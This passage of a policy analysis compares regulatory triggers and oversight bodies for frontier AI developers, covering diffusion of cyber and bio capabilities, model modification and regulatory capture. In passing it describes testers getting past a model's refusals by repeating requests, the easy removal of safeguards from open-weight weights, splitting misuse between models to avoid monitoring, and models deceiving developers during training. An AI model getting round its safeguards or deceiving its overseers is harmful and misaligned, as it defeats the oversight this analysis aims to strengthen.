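| Giant laboratory | $20 billion | $30 billion | 10²⁷ |
| Distiller | $150 million | $100 million | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Bank | $50 million | $40 billion | 10²² |
| Small firm with a new method | $80 million | None | 5 × 10²⁴ |

Applying each type of trigger to these figures gives the following results.

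| Trigger | Giant laboratory | Distiller | Bank | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| $1 billion in research spending | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 10²⁵ operations, or designation by a regulator | Caught | Caught if designated | Missed | Caught if designated |
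| Dangerous capability found in tests | Caught | Probably caught, if someone tests it | Possibly caught | Caught, if someone tests it |
| Use in lending decisions | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |

The compute, revenue and spending tests all cover only the largest firm. For firms like these, the duties a rule imposes matter far more than which of the three tests it uses.

The triggers give different results in less typical cases. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on hundreds of small models working together might never train one with 10²⁶ operations, so only the spending test would cover it. A company that spent $140 million on a single large run would exceed the compute threshold but fall far short of $1 billion in spending. As computing gets cheaper, more companies should fall into this second group, and most won't be at the frontier. That favours the spending test, as long as someone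 keeps the $1 billion figure up to date.

Whether the rules cover the bank depends on whose compute the law counts. Suppose someone else used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model the bank downloaded. If the law attributed that compute to anyone who modified the model, the bank would cross the compute threshold, and its $40 billion in revenue would make it a large developer. It would then face the same rules as the giant because of a $50 million project. A draft statute by Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result. That would be harmless only if the law also tested the bank's own spending or compute. SB 1047 would have avoided the problem by covering a firm that fine-tuned a covered model only if the firm used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

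A law could reach the distiller indirectly by requiring covered developers to look for and report customers who collect their models' answers on a huge scale. This would make distillation slower and more expensive, but the distiller could spread its questions among many accounts, and the duty wouldn't cover a model it had already trained.

Nobody is in the same position with the small firm. Toner and Fist suggest making data-centre operators check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing, but the small firm's final training run would probably not stand out, because it would cost only about $7 million at the earlier price of $2 an hour. A regulator would have to hear about it from the firm, one of its employees or an outside researcher.

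If the new method attracted $2 billion from investors and the firm planned to spend most of it that year, the spending test would cover the firm immediately. The revenue test might not cover it for another year or two, until it had built a product and found customers. By then the firm would probably have trained several more models.

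## What would rules for the leading firms miss?

Rules that cover only the leading AI firms would help catch many new dangers early, but would do little once other developers could build equally dangerous models. They could also fail to cover a newcomer with a better method, or a company that changes or combines models others made.

### Why leaders usually meet a danger first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why it makes sense to watch the biggest spenders. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more developers can afford any given level of performance. Training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. But the same improvements let every developer get more for its money, so a firm that kept spending $1,000 could train something better. If a dangerous ability appears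 only above some level of performance, the biggest spender should reach it first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals.

Some dangerous capabilities may not require a leading firm's resources. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when better performance stops being useful, as when a weaker model already finds every flaw in a program.

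Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can learn how advanced AI has become by watching the largest projects, but that to stop novices hacking a power grid it has to control a fixed level of ability, which costs less to reach every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. She thinks trying to block access indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective. She would treat the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" and use it to prepare.

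### How long is there to prepare?

The measured lags suggest that society has months rather than years. Open-weight models trail the best public closed models by three or four months in general and by four to seven in cybersecurity, though by up to ten on private tests. The time available also depends on what the leader does before release:

time to prepare = public lag + warning before the leader's release − time lost before anyone acts

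If a developer warns people two months before releasing a model, and followers match it five months after the release, people who take a month to respond have six months left to prepare. Theft of the model could leave them no time, so requiring leading firms to protect their models also helps slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured for open-weight models didn't show whether they would match those jumps. By October, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was two points behind GPT-5.5 on Barry's index, so defenders had only about half a year before it nearly matched at least one of the jumps.

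Anthropic tried to use the time by giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, and by scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Fixing flaws was much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the open-source projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

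This was an early count, and Anthropic expected many more fixes soon. But it estimated that the scans had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. Fixing them all within six months would take 150 fixes a week, twice the number that maintainers had completed in total. Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster, repairing more than 2,100 in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model. How long repairs take therefore depends heavily on whether someone is paid to make them.

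A fix also doesn't protect people until they install it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered his views after a wave of critical flaws came to light that month. He took reports of strained security teams as a sign that the system was working. That is plausible, but strained teams would also have less capacity to handle the next wave.

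Biology is harder. Lawfare treated Anthropic's 2025 warning about the weapons-related abilities of Claude Opus 4 as an early sign of what widely available models would later be able to do. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad vaccines. Some of this could start within months, but a new vaccine could easily take longer than the buffer lasts. Pilz and colleagues also point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

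### If dangerous models become common

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the leading firms might be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to how those models should be regulated. A second set of firm-based rules might work while only a manageable number of developers had such models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who could own or use a model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation.

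They would instead invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly recommends adaptation as a complement to controlling what AI models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the best defensive tools will probably be frontier models, so governments would still need to oversee the firms that make them. Those firms would still be the first to encounter new problems, such as a model that deceives its developer during training.

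Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further and agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. This is probably right about abilities that have already spread, but not about the newest ones. The US government's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Rules for the leading firms can't stop an ability from spreading, but they can require early warning and give defenders first access.

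### A newcomer no list includes

Research on why incumbents fail suggests that the next breakthrough could come from a firm no regulator is watching. Newcomers took the lead in each of the four waves of change that Henderson and Clark studied. Suppose leading models take 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which would cost about $700 million at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. If a new firm found a method that needed a tenth of the compute, it could match those models for about $70 million.

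The firm finishes its model in July 2027, having spent $150 million that year. It releases the model in October, raises $3 billion, and plans to spend $1.5 billion of that in 2028. In April 2028 it trains a larger model that passes 10²⁶ operations. Its revenue is $200 million in 2028 and $900 million in 2029.

| Trigger | When the rules first apply | Delay after the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending above $1 billion this year | January 2028 | 6 months |
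| A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | April 2028 | 9 months |
| Spending above $1 billion last year | January 2029 | 18 months |
| Revenue above $500 million last year | January 2030 | 30 months |

A trigger based on plans would apply a year sooner than one based on past spending, which is a good reason to keep that part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. But even the fastest of these triggers would apply three months after the model's release. Under the test of past spending, other developers would probably have matched the first model by August 2028, ten months after its release and before the rules applied.

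The newcomer would also have to keep its method secret to hold its lead. If a leading firm learned the method and used it with ten times the newcomer's compute, the main estimate by Mertens and colleagues implies that the firm could score about 69% on a test where the newcomer scored 50%. The danger would then be greatest at a firm the rules already covered. But if the newcomer did keep its method secret from rivals, regulators might not learn of it either.

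A completely unknown developer is less likely than this example may suggest. Experienced researchers founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and anyone following where such people went could have identified both firms early. Large firms also bought some of the most promising deep learning start-ups. But regulators could identify a firm early and still lack the legal power to inspect it.

A trigger based on dangerous capabilities could cover the newcomer in July 2027, but only if somebody tested its model. These tests are more demanding than ordinary benchmarks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that they should measure how much closer the model brings someone to causing harm, which depends on what that person could already do. Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but they advise caution while experts disagree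 about the evidence.

A reporting duty would take less work. Rules could require developers to send the regulator a short notice before releasing a model, or using it extensively in-house, if the model came close to the best public models on a few standard tests. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 developers with models on the market at the end of 2025, so the regulator could manage even if every one of them sent a notice. Most start-ups would be happy to say they had matched OpenAI, since it would help them raise money. The duty would work worst for a firm that wanted no attention, such as a trading company that used its model only to trade.

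A regulator could also have the power to designate a firm that meets none of the other triggers, as the European Commission can designate a model. Caputo points out that the EU's rules probably work best when officials already know which few companies to watch, because they can't examine every general-purpose model. Notices would help officials know where to look.

Designation after a notice and a brief outside test seems the best of these options. At first, the newcomer might only have to protect its model and method from theft, test for the most serious dangers, and warn the regulator before releasing the model's weights. It should be able to appeal its designation, since established firms would have an interest in persuading the regulator to burden a new rival.

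### Firms that modify or combine models

The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what others do with it. Users can remove its safeguards, train it for a new purpose or connect it to other software. AISI notes that people with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse training that taught it to refuse harmful requests.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

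Modifying a model can also make it much more capable. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Z.ai was improving its own model, but the licence for GLM-5.2 let others with enough compute and skill build on it too. Using a model in an attack takes less compute and skill than improving it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found open-source AI agents being used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

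Rules for the leading firms can also miss misuse that is split between models. A company could use a closed model to plan a complicated project and an open-weight model for the steps the closed model refuses. The closed model's developer would see only harmless requests, and the open-weight model's developer would see nothing.

The best reply is to give each duty to the firm that can carry it out. Before releasing a model's weights, the original developer can train a copy to be as harmful as possible and test that copy. A company that modifies a model can test what it changed, and one that combines several models can test the whole system. The developer of a closed model can still monitor customers and withdraw access. None of these measures would stop a criminal who downloads a model and ignores the law, which is another reason to invest in defences.

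### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

It might seem simpler to put all the duties on the company that adapts a model, since it knows what the model is for. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this could reduce safety. In their model, a generalist builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The players move in this order:

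1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist invests in the system and chooses its initial level of safety.
4. The specialist can improve it further before they sell it. If either firm pulls out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms invest in, and customers pay more for a safer product. If b₀ is the safety level the generalist reaches, b₁ is the final level and the generalist gets a share s of the revenue, then with all costs and prices set to 1 the profits are:

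generalist's profit = s·b₁ − b₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − s)·b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

Because of the squares, each extra improvement costs more than the last, so it is cheaper for the firms to divide the work. The table shows results for firms that share revenue equally, under two sets of minimum levels taken from Laufer and colleagues.

| Minimum safety | Generalist reaches | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
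|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, each firm does half the safety work and safety reaches 0.50. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop investing in safety. It knows that the specialist will do all the work needed to meet the minimum, because the specialist would still make a tiny profit, which it would lose by pulling out. The specialist stops at the minimum, so safety falls to 0.49.

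The effect can be larger. If the firms split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. A lower minimum has no effect, because the generalist earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety below the unregulated level. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets some, there is a weak rule for the specialist that reduces safety.

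In this example, suitable minimums for both firms double the level of safety and raise both firms' profits. The firms couldn't achieve this by promising to invest more, because each would gain by doing less than it had promised. The law makes the promises credible, which may be one honest reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

This is an argument against weak rules aimed only at companies that adapt AI, and it mostly supports covering the leading developers. In the simple version of the model, a minimum for the generalist alone doesn't backfire, since the specialist still adds its own 0.25. But the model assumes that a specialist can make up for safety work the generalist skipped, which is unlikely if the AI has a hidden tendency to deceive. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that every company still in the market obeys.

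### Do the rules protect the firms they cover?

The weak rule in that example wipes out nearly all the specialist's profit and raises the generalist's by about 30%. Regulation can strengthen large firms more directly, because some compliance costs are about the same for firms of any size. If safety reports and audits cost $15 million a year, they would take 10% of the budget of a lab that spends $150 million and 0.1% of the budget of one that spends $15 billion.

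Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high threshold spares small firms and so reduces the pressure towards concentration. The arithmetic supports them. With a threshold of $1 billion in research spending, that $15 million would be at most about 1.5% of a covered firm's budget, which is unlikely to determine which firms survive. A firm just below the threshold might delay some spending to avoid crossing it, but lawmakers could reduce that incentive by phasing in the duties.

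High thresholds don't solve the problem if the rules restrict growth. Suppose the law barred each covered firm from more than doubling its training compute each year. A covered challenger with half the leader's compute could then never catch up as long as the leader kept doubling its own. This problem could arise under proposals such as the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast developers expand. A limit on the total compute any one firm could use would slow the leader without holding back the challenger, but it would be harder to set.

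Rules can also move risk to firms they don't cover. If the leaders have to delay a release, some customers and researchers may go to less careful developers. Axios reports that Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead with models for cybersecurity while some American ones slowed releases over security risks. A two-month delay gives followers two more months to close a three- or four-month gap, but it also gives defenders that time to prepare if they can use the model in the meantime.

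## Can regulators understand what the leading firms know?

Government evaluators can test a finished frontier model for dangers they know to look for, but they know much less about how developers build it. They usually need the developer's consent to access a closed model before its release. Notices and safety reports help only if somebody in government can judge what the firms disclose.

A regulator therefore needs absorptive capacity too. Suppose a developer reports that its new model did badly on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. An official with no background in the subject could check little more than whether the report arrived on time. An expert would ask whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, how many attempts they allowed and whether the model could search the internet. A longer report would help the expert, but it wouldn't help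 an official who doesn't know what to look for.

### Access, expertise and authority

A regulator can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but experts can't judge frontier developers' methods because the companies keep them secret. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments therefore know mainly what the companies have chosen to tell them.

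Hadfield proposes requiring developers to register their most advanced models with the government. They would confidentially disclose each model's size, training compute and data, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. The registry's staff would gain expertise by seeing disclosures from every developer, which no single firm can see. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

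Legal authority without expertise also achieves little. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), cited early laws to protect children in factories, which did little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, but it started with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

In 2026 the American government showed that it could stop a model, but it had no settled way to decide when it should. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

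An oversight regime can also have access and expertise but no authority. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that they agreed to adopt internal controls, stress-test their systems and employ independent evaluators. The accord is voluntary, though *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding". An evaluator working under the accord could find a serious danger and have no legal power to delay the release.

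### What public evaluators can do now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the government, so it can persuade developers but can't give them orders. In mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Leading developers let it test models before release and share some information about how they develop them. The government has since promised AISI another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

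CAISI, its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, seems to have much less money. Granted AI, a site that advises grant applicants, puts CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 at $10 million in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, that budget would last about two hours, and AISI's yearly budget would last less than a day. Testing a model costs far less than building one, but neither body could afford to reproduce a frontier developer's experiments.

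CAISI has good access for its size. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. This lets CAISI measure what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, which a test of the public version might not reveal.

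CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, and judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission, because anyone could download the model.

An evaluator can miss a danger because it can't afford enough testing. AISI warned in July that cheaper tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model produces a working attack in 2% of its attempts. An evaluator who can pay for ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing one succeed. The chance rises to 98% with 200 attempts, and a criminal with plenty of computing power might make thousands.

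Tests of a finished model also reveal little about the developer's conduct. They can't show whether its security would stop a thief or whether managers ignored a warning from staff. The British government plans to support ways to check developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but it hasn't yet given details.

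Responsibility for evaluating models is now divided in the United States. An executive order in June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He asked the administration to let it keep publishing, partly because the results help outside researchers.

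The National Security Agency has expertise that CAISI lacks, and a report explaining how to carry out a new attack should stay secret. But an agency that publishes nothing can't benefit from outsiders finding its mistakes. CAISI has since released its assessment of GLM-5.2, so publication hasn't stopped completely. It also has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its role as leading unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers.

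### A specialist public agency

The simplest way to give a regulator expertise is to hire experts, but the main objection is that governments can't afford them. Thomas puts the cost of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and argues that Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. CAISI's reported budget would pay for ten such engineers, leaving nothing for computing.

AISI is good evidence that the problem is less severe than this suggests. Paying each of its technical staff $1 million would exceed its £66 million budget, so it must pay most of them much less. Some people presumably accept lower pay because they think the work is important or because they want to see models before release. But a small institute may be able to find a hundred such people more easily than a large regulator could find a thousand.

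Regulators are also vulnerable to political pressure. American presidents can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, as Thomas notes, so a new administration could quickly change what an agency tests or publishes. A developer could also win lighter treatment by lobbying the White House, even if the agency had excellent engineers.

### A supervised industry body

Thomas would use a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google has proposed a similar body for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another proposal.

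In Thomas's version, every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The body's technical staff would draft the rules, helped by engineers on loan from the developers. Separate enforcement staff would examine how members trained and monitored their models. Even models that a developer used only internally would have to pass safety tests. A developer could appeal a decision to the body's board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a federal court.

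The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also tell the industry body to propose a rule on a subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects developers to cooperate because they would rather write the rules themselves. He also thinks they would want the body to examine their rivals. That is plausible when a rule costs one firm more than another, but less plausible when they would all prefer a weaker rule.

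The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a body like this tends to become a government regulator. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, American stock exchanges largely governed themselves. SEC chairman William O. Douglas compared the government's power to a shotgun kept "behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the exchanges' rules and to enforce the law directly.

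The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving coercive power to a private body without government supervision. A federal appeals court found in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A ban on releasing a model could cost an AI developer billions of dollars, so courts would probably want at least as much review. Each extra review slows the private body, and speed was one of the main reasons to create it.

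Cato is probably right about speed, but its objection weakens the case for private expertise less, because even a closely supervised body could use industry money to pay engineers $1 million a year. The proposal's value therefore depends largely on whether pay or slow procedure is the bigger obstacle for a public agency. AISI's success in recruiting suggests that pay may not be the bigger obstacle, at least in Britain.

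Cato instead proposes several private bodies, each specialising in one kind of risk and answering to an existing federal agency. A body for biological risks, for example, might answer to the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them, and federal agencies would keep the power to punish a developer or block a model. Specialists might write better tests, but a model that deceives its users doesn't fit neatly into biology or cybersecurity. Dividing scarce experts among several bodies could also leave each with too few. Cato itself warns that developers might try to come under whichever body seemed most lenient.

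### Licensed private evaluators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorise and oversee several private bodies. These bodies would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Ball wants the certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, because nobody yet knows which approach works best.

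The more the legal protection is worth, the stricter certifiers can be. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $5 billion because a customer misused its model. Protection would then be worth about $50 million a year, so the developer would gain by joining if certification and the required safety work cost $40 million a year, but not if they cost $60 million. It might pay a little more to gain public trust. But if courts rarely held developers responsible for misuse, the protection would be worth very little, and only a lenient certifier would attract many customers.

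Developers would also have reason to prefer a lenient certifier if a strict one offered the same protection. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the certifiers. But officials would still need enough expertise to tell a lenient certifier from an efficient one.

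The proposals differ most in who would have the final say over a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Who would judge the developer | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Public agency | Government staff | The agency, if the law gave it that power |
| Thomas's industry body | The body's own staff | The body or its supervisor, subject to appeal |
| Cato's specialised bodies | Private experts in each kind of risk | A federal agency |
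| Ball's certifiers | A private body the developer had chosen | No certifier could stop a developer that stayed out |

### When the experts come from the firms

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee. The risk is unusually high in frontier AI because so few firms employ people who have trained the most advanced models. In mid-2026 AISI's chief technology officer was a former head of OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such people bring tacit knowledge that AISI would struggle to get otherwise. They may also share their former colleagues' assumptions about which risks are serious, or hope to work with them again.

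Their careers aren't evidence that AISI has been lenient with anyone. Its warning about cheap tests implies that developers should accept longer and more expensive ones. But the warning is only weak evidence of independence, since outsiders can't see what AISI chose not to publish.

Voluntary access may be a bigger problem than recruitment. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer might find it harder to get early access to its next model. A legal right to inspect models would remove much of that pressure, as would having evaluators work inside the firms, which the SAFE AI Act would require. Governments can also come to depend on developers in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million worth of free model use, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory. The laboratory won't regulate AI developers, but ministers might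 be more reluctant to penalise companies that support it.

Some safeguards against conflicts of interest would make it harder to recruit experts. A regulator could require new staff to sell their shares in AI developers and ban them from working for a developer for a year after they leave. Suppose an engineer gives up a salary of $1 million a year to work for the government for two years at $200,000 a year. She would lose $1.6 million in pay, and the ban could cost her up to $1 million more. Barring staff from evaluating their former employers and shortening the ban would cost recruits less.

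Thomas's main safeguard is a board on which independent members outnumber those from industry. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. If the industry members voted together, they would need only two public members' votes for a majority. Thomas would also require new independent members to win the support of most industry members. This should produce members whom developers respect, but would also let developers reject anyone they expected to be strict.

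The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set by law. This is a stronger safeguard than relying on donations, because no developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. Google and a few others would still pay much of the levy and could lobby Congress to lower it, but that is harder than cutting off a donation.

The history of securities regulation supports giving the government supervisor strong powers. Congress expanded the SEC's authority over four decades because the exchanges hadn't regulated themselves well enough. An AI law should probably include those powers from the start. The history is weaker evidence on whether independent board members or limits on changing jobs prevent capture. FINRA oversees roughly 3,000 firms, so no single broker matters much to it. An AI body might have only five or ten members, who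 could more easily agree to keep the rules weak.

A supervisor doesn't need as many experts as the industry body to catch lax testing, because it can retest a random sample of models. Suppose the industry body misses a serious danger in a fifth of the models it approves, and the supervisor's own tests always find it. Retesting ten models would give the supervisor an 89% chance of catching at least one mistake. The supervisor would need a small team that could run those tests without the developers' help, and a legal right to obtain the models.
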